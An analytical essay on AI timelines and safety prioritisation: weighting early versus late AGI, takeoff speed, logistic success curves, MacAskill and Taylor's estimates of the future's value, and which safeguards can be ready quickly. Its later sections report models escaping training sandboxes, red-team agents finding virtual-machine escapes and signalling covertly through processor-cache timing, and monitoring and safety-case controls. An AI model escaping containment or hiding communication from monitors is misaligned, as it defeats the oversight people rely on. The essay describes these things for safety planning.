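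A fast takeoff makes the neglect worse. Forethought expects governments and donors to put more resources into safety once rapid progress begins, and a short takeoff gives them less time to do so. Suppose people do one unit of safety work a year for three years before takeoff, then five units a year during it. They do 8 units in total if takeoff lasts one year and 28 if it lasts five. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, an extra unit of work is worth 3.5 times as much in the one-year takeoff, provided people can use it just as well in the shorter time.

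But early scenarios may not stay this neglected. Australia's planned regulator and New York's reporting law mean that some governments will be working on the problem even if AGI comes soon. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* predicts that charitable funding will also grow, and faster than investments in AI companies, so a dollar invested now and given away later would be a smaller share of the total. Manifund therefore thinks a large donor should give 30–50% of their current charitable budget before the end of 2029, whereas the philosopher Will MacAskill had suggested about 5% in a draft. If many donors take Manifund's advice, early scenarios will become less neglected, and the case for putting still more money into them will weaken.

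### More of the danger may lie there

Forethought expects takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems permanently take control from humans, to be higher if AGI comes early. Safety researchers would have had fewer years to find solutions, and people would know less about related subjects such as computer security. The best counterargument is that current AI may be unusually safe. Today's language models learn from human writing and pick up a good understanding of human values, which may make it easier to train them to act on those values. A later kind of AI, such as one trained from scratch to win strategy games, might have no such understanding. Forethought still thinks the overall risk is probably higher with early AGI.

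If the total risk of catastrophe is low, most of it could come from worlds where AGI arrives unusually early. The AI policy researcher Oscar Delaney calls this the firefighting argument in *What timelines to act on* (2026). He suggests that for someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely, the median catastrophe might happen in a world where AGI arrives around the 20th percentile of their timeline, the date by which they think AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving. The invented numbers below illustrate why the argument depends on the overall risk.

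| | Risk if AGI is early (20% chance) | Risk if AGI is late (80% chance) | Overall risk | Share of the risk in early worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 5% | 10% | 60% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 70% | 74% | 24% |

On the optimist's estimates, early worlds' share of the total risk is three times their probability, while on the pessimist's it is barely higher than their probability. This is partly because the risk within early worlds can't exceed 100%, which limits their share of the total to their probability divided by the overall risk. With a 20% chance of early arrival and an overall risk of 74%, the limit is 27%.

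One objection is that knowing where the risk is highest doesn't show where effort will reduce it most. A house already burning fiercely is in more danger than a house with a smoking toaster, but a bucket of water will do more good in the house with the toaster. The rule at the start of this section requires an estimate of the improvement, and the level of risk only sets an upper limit on that improvement. For example, a 3% risk can be reduced by at most three percentage points.

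The upper limit on how much risk a measure can remove still matters. Suppose a safety measure removes a tenth of the risk in the optimist's late worlds, lowering it from 5% to 4.5%. In the early worlds, where the risk is 30%, the measure would need to remove only a sixtieth of the risk to achieve the same half-point reduction, so it could be a sixth as effective in proportion and do as much good. This is a reason to expect measures to do more good in riskier worlds, but it doesn't hold if a measure takes six years and AGI arrives in four. Greenblatt says that this step in his own argument depends on how large he thinks the risk is and which measures he thinks work best. When the risk is very high, some people draw the opposite conclusion and would set aside the worlds that look doomed.

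A fast takeoff raises the risk of AI takeover because people and their safeguards have less time to keep up. But this makes early worlds more dangerous than late ones only to the extent that fast takeoff is more likely when AI arrives early. Suppose takeover risk is 30% if takeoff lasts under a year and 5% otherwise, whatever the date. If the chance of such a takeoff is 40% with early arrival and 25% with late arrival (double the odds, as assumed earlier), the risk is 15% in early worlds and about 11% in late ones, so early worlds are only about a third more dangerous.

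If early arrival has a 20% chance, worlds where AGI arrives early and takeoff is fast would account for 8% of the probability and 20% of the risk. Worlds where AGI arrives late and takeoff is fast would account for half the risk. If fast takeoff is the main reason to worry about early arrival, it is also a reason to worry about late arrival with a fast takeoff. Early worlds are several times as dangerous as late ones only if the shortage of preparation also matters a great deal.

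### Today's knowledge fits early worlds better

Work done now is more likely to suit a world where AGI arrives by 2028 than one where it arrives in 2045. If it arrives by 2028, one of today's leading companies will probably build it, with methods that researchers can already study, and many of today's politicians will still be in office. By 2045, the leading companies could be Chinese, the method could be unrelated to language models, and the field could have been through an "AI winter", a long slump in investment and progress.

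In an earlier paper, Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of planning for distant problems. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind was the real danger. He concludes that people should first spend a decade or so setting priorities, improving their skills and building up the field, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. That advice assumes there will be time to do the research later. If AGI is a few years away, much of it has to happen now, and the people doing it can see fairly clearly what they are working on.

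Forethought adds that people who care about AI safety now have unusual access to the leading AI companies. Many work at or with these companies, which makes the companies more likely to adopt a new safety technique. These people would probably lose some of this influence if governments took over AI development, and more if China took the lead.

Greenblatt also expects people to think more clearly about a near, concrete problem than about a distant one. Cotton-Barratt noted in 2015 that this could also count against giving early AGI extra weight, because people who like concrete problems may already give them too much attention. But he thought fear of embarrassment had a stronger effect. People avoid preparing for early AGI because twenty years of such work will look wasted if AGI doesn't come. The heads of AI companies now talk openly about AGI arriving soon, so that fear has probably faded,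 and there is probably less reason to correct for it.

An early-arrival world is only partly predictable if takeoff is fast. Davidson and Houlden thought better software alone might produce more than ten years of AI progress in less than one. The systems at the end of that year could then be as unfamiliar as those a planner would otherwise expect a decade later, and a safety technique that works on today's models might fail halfway through. Companies, governments and chip factories can't change nearly as much in a year, so plans that depend on who will be in charge should stay useful longer than plans that depend on how the models work.

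### Putting numbers on the weights

Trevor Levin, of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), turns these arguments into a calculation in Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* (2026). He starts from the dates of the most important decisions about AI instead of the date of AGI. Some of those decisions have probably already been made, and others, such as how to use AI to improve civilisation, will come years after AI can do everything people can.

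Greenblatt gave Levin rough figures for how this importance is spread over time: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This is much later than his forecast for AI automating its own research, which he thinks is as likely as not to have happened by March 2031. Only a little under 30% of the important decisions will have been made by then, if their importance is spread evenly within each period.

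Levin then multiplies Greenblatt's figure for each period by that period's leverage, which he sets at 3 before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods, and one third after 2036. The products are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3. Dividing each product by this total gives the weights in the second row of the table. The other rows use the same figures from Greenblatt with different multipliers.

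| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Half the weight falls before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | End of 2034 |
| 3, 1, 1, ⅓ (Levin's choice) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | Start of 2030 |
| 1.5, 1, 1, ⅓ | 28% | 31% | 25% | 16% | Late 2031 |
| 1, 1, 1, ⅓ | 20% | 34% | 27% | 18% | Mid-2032 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% | Early 2032 |

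Levin's multipliers raise the weight of the years before 2029 to almost three times its unadjusted 15%. If the multiplier for those years is 1.5, their weight less than doubles, and 2029–2032 becomes the most important period. If it is 1, their weight still rises to 20%, but only because the years after 2036 count for less. The discount on the distant future matters about as much as the bonus for the near future, since removing either moves the halfway point of the total weight from the start of 2030 to the first half of 2032.

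The multipliers have a weak basis. Levin adapted them crudely from the median answers to a slightly different question in his organisation's 2024 internal survey. He says they could be "totally wrong", but he thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as those for smaller ones. The survey is also two years old, and attention to AI safety has changed a lot since then.

The two sets of numbers are also hard to combine, because Greenblatt's figures are for when decisions happen, while most of the arguments for leverage are about when AGI arrives. A decision in 2034 could belong to a world where AGI came in 2028, and it isn't clear that it should get the lower multiplier. Anyone who adds extra weight for high risk also has to check that they haven't already counted it, because great danger already makes a decision important. Levin avoids some of these problems by relying on neglect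 and predictability and leaving out the risk argument.

Even a small adjustment for leverage can change a decision. In Levin's own example, someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 to the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. Suppose that all the importance before 2029 falls in the two years of study. Without any adjustment for leverage, the degree is slightly better, scoring 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for going straight to work. Applying the multiplier of 3 to the 15 points before 2029 raises the score for going straight to work to 90, while the degree still scores 63. Any multiplier above 1.2 favors going straight to work, so the case for skipping the degree doesn't require a figure as high as Levin's.

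### Planning for the 30th percentile

Delaney weighs the arguments on both sides and finds the case for prioritizing early arrival a bit stronger. He suggests that the AI safety community should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile of its timeline, the date by which AGI has a 30% chance of having arrived. He regards this as a simplification, since in theory people should add up the effects of their work across all possible dates.

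The rule moves a confident forecaster's planning date only a little. Interpolating between the forecasts given earlier puts Greenblatt's 30th percentile around March 2029, two years before his median, and Ord's around 2033, five years before his. They would still plan for dates about four years apart (and for somewhat different milestones), so the rule doesn't resolve their disagreement about timelines.

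In Greenblatt's figures for decision importance, the 30th percentile falls in mid-2031. Levin's method gives the same date as its halfway point if the first multiplier is about 1.9 and the others are unchanged. Delaney's modest preference for early arrival therefore implies that effort before 2029 is about twice as valuable as effort over the following eight years, while Levin's calculation assumes it is three times as valuable.

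Neither rule implies that everyone should do the same thing. Delaney thinks people already inside AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, while school pupils should prepare for later dates, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Greenblatt says the case for focusing on early arrival weakens if much of the best work is about making the future go well once people have avoided catastrophe, and if that work achieves more when AGI comes late. He doubts both conditions but is very uncertain. Forethought gives them more weight, and its rough estimates favour focusing on later arrival for that kind of work.

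The earlier estimate gave early arrival and fast takeoff together a 10% to 35% chance within five years. If extra effort does 1.5 times as much good in that world as elsewhere, that world deserves 14% to 45% of the total weight. If it does three times as much good, the range is 25% to 62%. A multiplier of 1.5 is easier to defend than one of 3, because a fast takeoff strengthens the argument from neglect but makes the techniques harder to predict and leaves less time for any measure to work.

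## Could a fast takeoff make those worlds too hard to influence?

Giving early-fast worlds extra weight makes sense only if people can still influence them. A takeoff of a few months might make failure so likely that more work would barely help. Whether that justifies putting the effort elsewhere depends on how the chance of success changes with effort.

### The success curve

Suppose that preventing an AI takeover requires an unknown amount of work. A small amount will almost certainly fall short and a huge amount will almost certainly be enough, so the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The logistic function is the usual formula for an S-shaped curve like this:

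**p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x − d)))**

Here *p* is the chance of success, *x* is the total effort in suitable units, and *d* is the effort that gives a 50% chance of success. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), so a little more effort helps most when *p* is 50% and hardly at all when *p* is close to 0% or 100%.

| Chance of success now | Gain from a little more effort, *p*(1 − *p*) | Chance of success if more work doubles the odds |
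|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.16 | 33% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 67% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 89% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 97% |

A planner who gives humanity a 5% chance in early-fast worlds and a 50% chance elsewhere should expect the same effort to do about five times as much good elsewhere. This reason to avoid early-fast worlds disappears if the planner thinks the odds there are even, because a little extra effort does the most good at even odds.

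The same curve implies that optimists should favor work on early worlds and pessimists work on late ones. The optimist in the earlier firefighting example put the risk of catastrophe at 30% with early AGI and 5% with late AGI. The slope is therefore 0.21 in early worlds and 0.05 in late ones, so effort aimed at early worlds does over four times as much good. The pessimist put the risks at 90% and 70%, which gives slopes of 0.09 and 0.21, so effort aimed at late worlds does more than twice as much good.

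These comparisons leave out neglect. If the difficulty of the problem could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, each doubling of work moves the same distance along the S-shaped curve. The gain from one more researcher-year is then *p*(1 − *p*) divided by the total work. In the earlier example, people did 8 units of safety work by the end of a one-year takeoff and 28 by the end of a five-year one. If the chance of success is 50% in the slower case, extra work does more good in the faster one as long as the chance of success there is above about 8%, because less total work is done there.

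When success is unlikely, a large effort can also add more to the chance of success with each doubling of the odds than a small one. Starting from a 5% chance, the first doubling adds about 4.5 percentage points and the fourth adds 16. A single donor may achieve little in a world that looks lost, while a government programme large enough to double the odds four times would raise the chance of success to 46%.

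### Playing to your outs

Delaney lists a related reason to focus on worlds where AGI arrives later, which he calls "playing to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that could turn a losing hand into a winning one, and a player who is losing does best to play as though it will come. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may also think that, if humanity survives, AGI probably came late. They might then prefer to work on worlds with late AGI, where they have a real chance of helping.

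*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* recommends this attitude in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, who had described humanity as in the "basement of the logistic success curve". But people have to identify a real out before they can play to it, and the piece mostly advises searching for outs, such as alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that buy time and slow arms races.

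Planners can count on AGI arriving late only to the extent that late arrival is likely. If a planner gives independent 30% chances to AGI arriving late, alignment being easy and governments cooperating, a plan that assumes all three is for a world with less than a 3% chance of occurring.

The same reasoning can favour work within early-fast worlds, because nobody knows how bad the odds there are. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 70% chance that the probability of success in such a world is only 5%, and a 30% chance that it is 50%. The average slope is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 0.11, almost half the maximum. More than two-thirds of that comes from the 50% case. The planner should therefore choose measures that would work if the problem turns out to be manageable, even though it probably isn't.

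### Making a slower takeoff more likely

People can also try to make a fast takeoff less likely. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would probably go better because safety researchers would know what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern might also grow to match concern about climate change and produce perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before.

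They concluded that technical safety researchers should generally focus on fast takeoffs, which are more neglected, but that people choosing an overall strategy shouldn't take a fast takeoff for granted, because their choices may affect how likely it is.

Their example was AI modelled closely on the brain. Its inner workings would probably be hard to understand, which would make it a bad kind of AI to have in a fast takeoff. But that could also make it hard for the AI to improve itself, so a fast takeoff would be less likely. A planner who considers only fast takeoffs would miss this possible benefit.

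An invented example shows how large that benefit could be. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance of happening, and the chance of success is 5% in a fast takeoff and 40% in a slow one. Lowering the probability of a fast takeoff from 20% to 19% raises the overall chance of success by 0.35 percentage points. To get the same gain without changing the probability of a fast takeoff, people would have to raise the chance of success in one from 5% to 6.75%. The worse the odds are in a fast takeoff, the more there is to gain by avoiding one. This approach is useful only to people who can affect takeoff speed, and commenters on Altman's argument pointed out that a single company may have little control over it.

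### Takeover risk and the quality of the future

Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor raise a different doubt about early worlds in Forethought's January 2026 note on leverage. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, so a planner has to consider how good that future would be as well as whether a takeover can be prevented. Likewise, improving that future is worth more if humanity is likely to avoid a takeover.

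Let *P* be the chance of avoiding a takeover and *K* the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The scale runs from 0, the value of the future after a takeover, to 1, the best future people could achieve. A footnote in Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, gives a formula for the total gain from an action:

**gain = (increase in *P*) × old *K* + new *P* × (increase in *K*)**

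For example, suppose *P* is 70% and *K* is 0.2. A project that raises *P* by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A project that raises *K* by 0.01 is worth 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007. If *P* were only 30%, the second project would be worth less than half as much, because a takeover would more often prevent the better future.

MacAskill and Taylor estimated *K* for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed that almost all the expected value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires success at several things in turn. The table gives their estimated chance of each success, assuming humanity avoids an AI takeover and succeeds at everything in the rows above. The last row is the product of each column, recalculated from their figures.

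| Chance of success | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values having power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
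| Avoiding failures of reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (*K*)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.16** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. Values are good enough if careful reflection would turn them into the best ones. People with such values might still lock them in too early or be persuaded by ideas that corrupt them. Groups that want different things might also fail to make deals that would benefit them all.

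2035 has the highest value in both columns. On Taylor's figures, a future saved from takeover is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much if AI research is automated in 2035 as it is if that happens in 2027. Work aimed at 2027 therefore has to reduce takeover risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to do as much good, or by 54% more on MacAskill's figures. For example, lowering the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) in the 2027 case.

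Forethought gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but her factors multiply to about 0.16. With the corrected figure, a 2035 future is worth about 75% more than a 2045 one, rather than the 93% in the note. The correction doesn't change the order of the three dates on her figures or the comparison between 2027 and 2035.

### How firm the estimates are

Taylor and MacAskill have little confidence in their numbers. Taylor calls most of hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about reflection and bargaining. They had expected a later arrival of AGI to make the future more valuable, but changed their minds while making the estimates. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 come out best. They consider the structure of the argument more important than the figures.

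Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from values and reflection, the two rows that are hardest to estimate. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding dictatorship and catastrophe, and not about whether the future is close to the best possible, would multiply only the first two rows. A 2035 future is then worth only 4% more than a 2027 one on Taylor's figures, and 6% more on MacAskill's. The 29% and 54% therefore depend heavily on the view that a merely decent future has little of the value of the best one.

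Those who accept that view should give early worlds less extra weight. Suppose extra effort reduces takeover risk 1.5 times as much in an early world as in one where AI research is automated in 2035. Dividing that 1.5 by 1.29 or 1.54 leaves a multiplier of about 1.0 to 1.2. The same division would reduce Levin's multiplier of 3 to about 2.

We can use the success curve to check whether early work is likely to clear this higher bar. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 80% in the 2035 case, and equal effort moves people equally far along the curve in both cases. On Taylor's figures, early work then does more good if the chance of avoiding a takeover in the 2027 case is between about 29% and 71%. On MacAskill's, the range is only 44% to 56%. If instead each doubling of total work moves people equally far along the curve, and the 2035 world gets 3.5 times as much work in total, the range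 on MacAskill's figures widens to between 8% and 92%. How neglected early worlds are may therefore matter more than the difference in the value of the future.

### How much comes from the speed of takeoff

MacAskill and Taylor expect takeoff to be faster if AGI comes early, and several of their estimates depend on this. The clearest example is the risk of a coup, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Taylor thinks the country that leads in AI may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If that country is the United States, she puts the risk of a coup there at 22% in the 2027 case, 10% in the 2035 case and 7% in the 2045 case. A slower takeoff gives officials more warning and more time to use trustworthy AI to respond, though some of the fall in risk comes from the world being better prepared in general.

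Her figures allow a rough test. In the 2027 case, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage and China 10%, and thinks a Chinese advantage would lead to extreme concentration of power about half the time. With the 2027 coup risk of 22%, the overall risk of extreme concentration is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. If the 2027 case had the 2035 coup risk of 10%, the total would fall to 13.5%, and the extra risk reduction that early work needs would fall from about 30% to 15%.

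Values and reflection also depend partly on takeoff speed. Taylor thinks a rapid takeoff makes it more likely that power will end up with about a hundred people, too many to count as extreme concentration but few enough that none of them may have good values. She also thinks leaders in a hurry are particularly likely to lock in values that are not quite right. If the early world matched 2035 on values and reflection as well as on coup risk, its future would be worth about 0.30, compared with 0.27 for 2035. An early world with a slow takeoff might therefore be the best one to save, and most of the note's objections to early worlds are objections to fast takeoff.

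The effect of speed on war is less clear. If takeoff is very fast, one country might win before its rivals have considered fighting, while a very slow takeoff would leave time for treaties, so Taylor suspects that war is most likely at speeds in between. Both authors put the risk of other catastrophes slightly higher for later dates, partly because the world would spend longer in the dangerous period before superintelligence. But they estimate that these risks are too small to change the totals much.

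### The argument about China

Readers' sharpest criticism concerned China. Taylor puts China's chance of a decisive advantage at 10% in the 2027 case, 30% in the 2035 case and 50% in the 2045 case, which is one of the main reasons the later futures look worse. One reader asked why the United States should be expected to lose its lead, and thought the note barely explained this major premise.

The premise has some support. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts an American victory if rapid progress comes in the next few years, but agrees that China would be in a strong position if it comes in the 2030s. The group thinks China could make large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforces its export controls poorly, or in the late 2030s if it enforces them well. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models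 several months or more behind the best American ones, a small gap compared with the eight years between 2027 and 2035. But it also describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in using AI throughout the economy than in building AGI, which makes a Chinese lead in AGI less likely.

A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thought China's best chance was to automate industry. That would fit Forethought's expectation that chip production will drive later accelerations, since China may be able to expand its factories faster. The commenter also thought such a lead would be less decisive and less permanent than one won through superintelligence, so it might carry a smaller risk of extreme concentration of power than Taylor assumes.

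If the sceptical reader is right to doubt that China's influence will grow, the case for early worlds gets weaker, because that growth is one reason to prefer them. If the two countries' chances of a decisive advantage were the same in 2035 as in 2027, and Taylor's other figures stayed the same, the value of the 2035 future would be 0.30 instead of 0.27. Early work would then have to reduce takeover risk by about 41% more than work aimed at 2035, instead of 29% more.

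*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* tentatively predicts that the average person would be fairly well off in a future led by the Chinese Communist Party. But it concludes that such a future would miss most of the possible value, because the best futures may need moral ideas that authoritarian states have rarely produced. Whether China leads therefore matters much more to someone who cares about reaching a near-best future than to someone who mainly wants people to live well.

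### Which work suits which world

Forethought's advice depends on what someone can contribute. Researchers and policymakers who already know the subject well and can start immediately should probably focus on early worlds when they work on takeover risk. If AGI comes soon, too few people will be able to use the available money, so an additional experienced person could plausibly reduce risk by the extra 30–50% that the estimates require. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an earlier discussion, argues that a slow takeoff could change the world so much that today's policy work no longer applies by the time it is needed. A fast takeoff leaves less time for such changes.

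This advice suits some experienced people better than others. Delaney notes that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to adopt safety rules, policy work may do more good in worlds where AGI arrives after it leaves office. An adviser in Washington would then be less likely than a researcher at an AI company to have influence if AGI arrives early, although New York and Australia have started to act without waiting for Washington. Delaney also notes that many people in AI safety are early in their careers and would have much more influence if AGI came later.

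MacAskill and Taylor think donors working on takeover risk should plan for dates closer to 2035, because organisations would have time to grow and train people. By then, AI systems may also be able to do safety research under human control, which would let a donor pay for thousands of equally skilled AI researchers without recruiting any of them. This would help most if takeoff is slow, because a one-year takeoff might leave only a few months in which AI is good enough to help and still weak enough to control.

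People who want to improve the future beyond preventing a takeover should tentatively focus on worlds where advanced AI arrives later, such as in 2045. Forethought expects humanity to have a better chance of avoiding a takeover in those worlds, so a takeover is less likely to undo the improvements. If that chance were 50% in a 2027 world and 80% in a 2045 world, work on the 2027 world would have to improve the future 1.6 times as much to match work on the 2045 world.

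It's unclear whether people could improve the future more in worlds where advanced AI arrives later. Researchers have studied dangers such as AI-assisted coups in depth for only a few years, and with another decade or two, they might find much better ways to help. But safety researchers now have ties to AI companies, which may make it easier to get unusual concerns, such as whether AI systems can suffer, taken seriously.

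A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* thought that much of this work implicitly assumes AGI will come late. They had seen almost no research on problems other than alignment that explained how to solve them if AGI came soon, and the best answer they knew of was to pause AI development. Their objection is strongest for work that needs years of reflection or debate, such as deciding what kind of civilisation people should want.

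Preventing coups may be an exception to the advice to focus on later dates, because the danger is greatest when takeoff is fast. Suppose some safeguards would halve the risk of a coup in the United States at any date. On Taylor's figures, they would raise the value of the future by about 0.026 in the 2027 case and 0.009 in the 2035 case. Even if the chance of avoiding an AI takeover were only 50% in the early case and 80% in the later one, the safeguards would do about 1.7 times as much good in the early case, if people could put them in place in time.

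## Which preparations still work when there is little time to react?

If advanced AI arrives early and takeoff is fast, any measure, including safeguards against a coup, helps only if people can put it in place in time. Three tests help identify measures that could be ready.

The first is lead time, or how long a measure takes to start working. A measure with a long lead time can still help if people start it early enough. New York's nine-month delay would use up most of a one-year takeoff, but a similar law signed today would take effect well before a takeoff that began in two years.

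The second test is whether people will act without a visible warning. If they won't, the clock starts later:

**total delay = time to notice the danger + time to decide + lead time**

If outside evaluators are already at work when a breach happens, a government doesn't have to wait for them. Australia heard about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened, and OpenAI took 65 days to turn a promise about outside evaluators into signed agreements. At those speeds, a government that demanded evaluators as soon as it heard about a breach would have them 148 days after the breach, which is about 40% of a one-year takeoff.

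The third test is whether a measure keeps its value if AGI comes late. Forethought expects detailed plans built on existing techniques to be most useful if AGI comes early, while outreach to students and support for politicians in junior offices should be more useful if it comes late. Some measures are useful either way, such as safety research aimed at early arrival, which also builds a community of researchers who can move to other problems if AGI takes longer.

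The table shows how nine measures do on the tests. The shorter lead times are based on what AI companies managed in 2026, and the rest are rough judgements.

| Measure | Lead time | Will people act without a visible warning? | Value if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security at AI developers | Days or weeks for fixes, much longer for a redesign | They can, but OpenAI did much of it after an attack | High, with constant upgrades |
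| Written safety plans using existing techniques | Weeks | Yes | Low once the techniques are out of date |
| Safety cases before training runs | About six weeks for a first version | Yes | High for the procedure, low for each case |
| Outside evaluators with standing access | One to two months | Yes | High if the access lasts |
| Pre-agreed thresholds for stopping | Weeks to write, minutes or hours to apply | Yes, but someone must still notice that AI has crossed one | Medium, because thresholds need updating |
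| Emergency powers for governments | Months to create, days to use | Seldom | High |
| New legislation | Nine months or more | Sometimes | High |
| Treaties | Years | Seldom | High |
| Training new researchers | One to several years | Yes | High |

The first five measures could all start to work within a year-long takeoff. The last three probably couldn't, unless people started on them well before the takeoff. Emergency powers could work quickly if a government already had them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* notes that Anthropic supports giving governments authority to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system. But in a fast takeoff, the most dangerous systems might be used only inside a company, and a power limited to deployment could miss them.

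Governments can also use existing laws, though not always quickly. In November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he counted the attack as one of 80 such incidents.

### Security and written plans

OpenAI fixed a good deal of its security in eleven days once it stopped other work. By September it was training its frontier models on a stored copy of the web, with no live internet access. On 20 September a model got out through a mistake in the network settings. According to the company's account, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI then paused frontier training, set teams of its own AI agents to attack its research systems, repaired weaknesses they found and resumed training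 on 1 October.

The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways out of the virtual machines meant to confine them, but no easy way to reach the internet without alerting OpenAI's monitors. They could also signal to one another by changing data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. A more capable model might find weaknesses that these agents missed, so a company would have to repeat the exercise throughout a takeoff.

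OpenAI could have started on the fixes much sooner. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes emails that two employees sent to executives months before the July attack. They worried that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The fixes could always have been made quickly, but they cost money and delayed research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring OpenAI later added uses roughly 20% as much computation as the work it monitors.

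A written plan takes fewer resources, and companies can prepare one before they need it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) comes close to a plan based on existing techniques. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's goals, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes (sealed environments that limit what the model can reach). Alignment and controls in the surrounding system become more important as the model gains wider access.

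Some of these preparations depend on how today's models work. Monitoring is easier, for example, when a model's written reasoning shows a plan to cheat before the model acts on it. A training method that made this reasoning unreadable would weaken monitoring, and in a fast takeoff such a method could appear within months.

Earlier company plans focused partly on who would decide. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which compares the plans from 2025, Google DeepMind would send its response to internal safety councils when a model reached an alert threshold. At OpenAI, an advisory group would report to the company's leadership and a board committee. Choosing the decision-makers in advance saves time, but they would also need to know which technique to try first and what to do if it failed.

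### Safety cases before training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

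OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Checking only before release would come too late for incidents like OpenAI's in July and September, when models still in testing or training got out of their sandboxes.

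*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing the safety of training runs. The safety case for a run has to cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how well the sandbox would contain the model, and how monitors would catch trouble. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is supposed to start a plan for pausing all the affected runs.

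A single veto can stop many more flawed runs than a majority vote, but it also blocks more safe ones. Suppose three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If stopping the run took a majority, they would stop it half the time, but if any one of them could veto it, they would stop it 87.5% of the time. If each reviewer also wrongly objected to 10% of safe runs, together they would block 27% of them.

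The benefit is smaller if the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, and senior people at one company share much of the same information and the same pressure to release. The executives who dismissed the two employees' warnings were under that pressure too.

Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI had introduced a version of this requirement by 9 November, six weeks after the proposal. Every research job in which an AI acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case. But the approved cases may fall well short of what an aircraft maker would have to produce. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects each new level of AI capability to bring complexity that makes rigorous arguments difficult. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts that even the complete proposal would be enough, although he thinks it would be far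 better than current practice.

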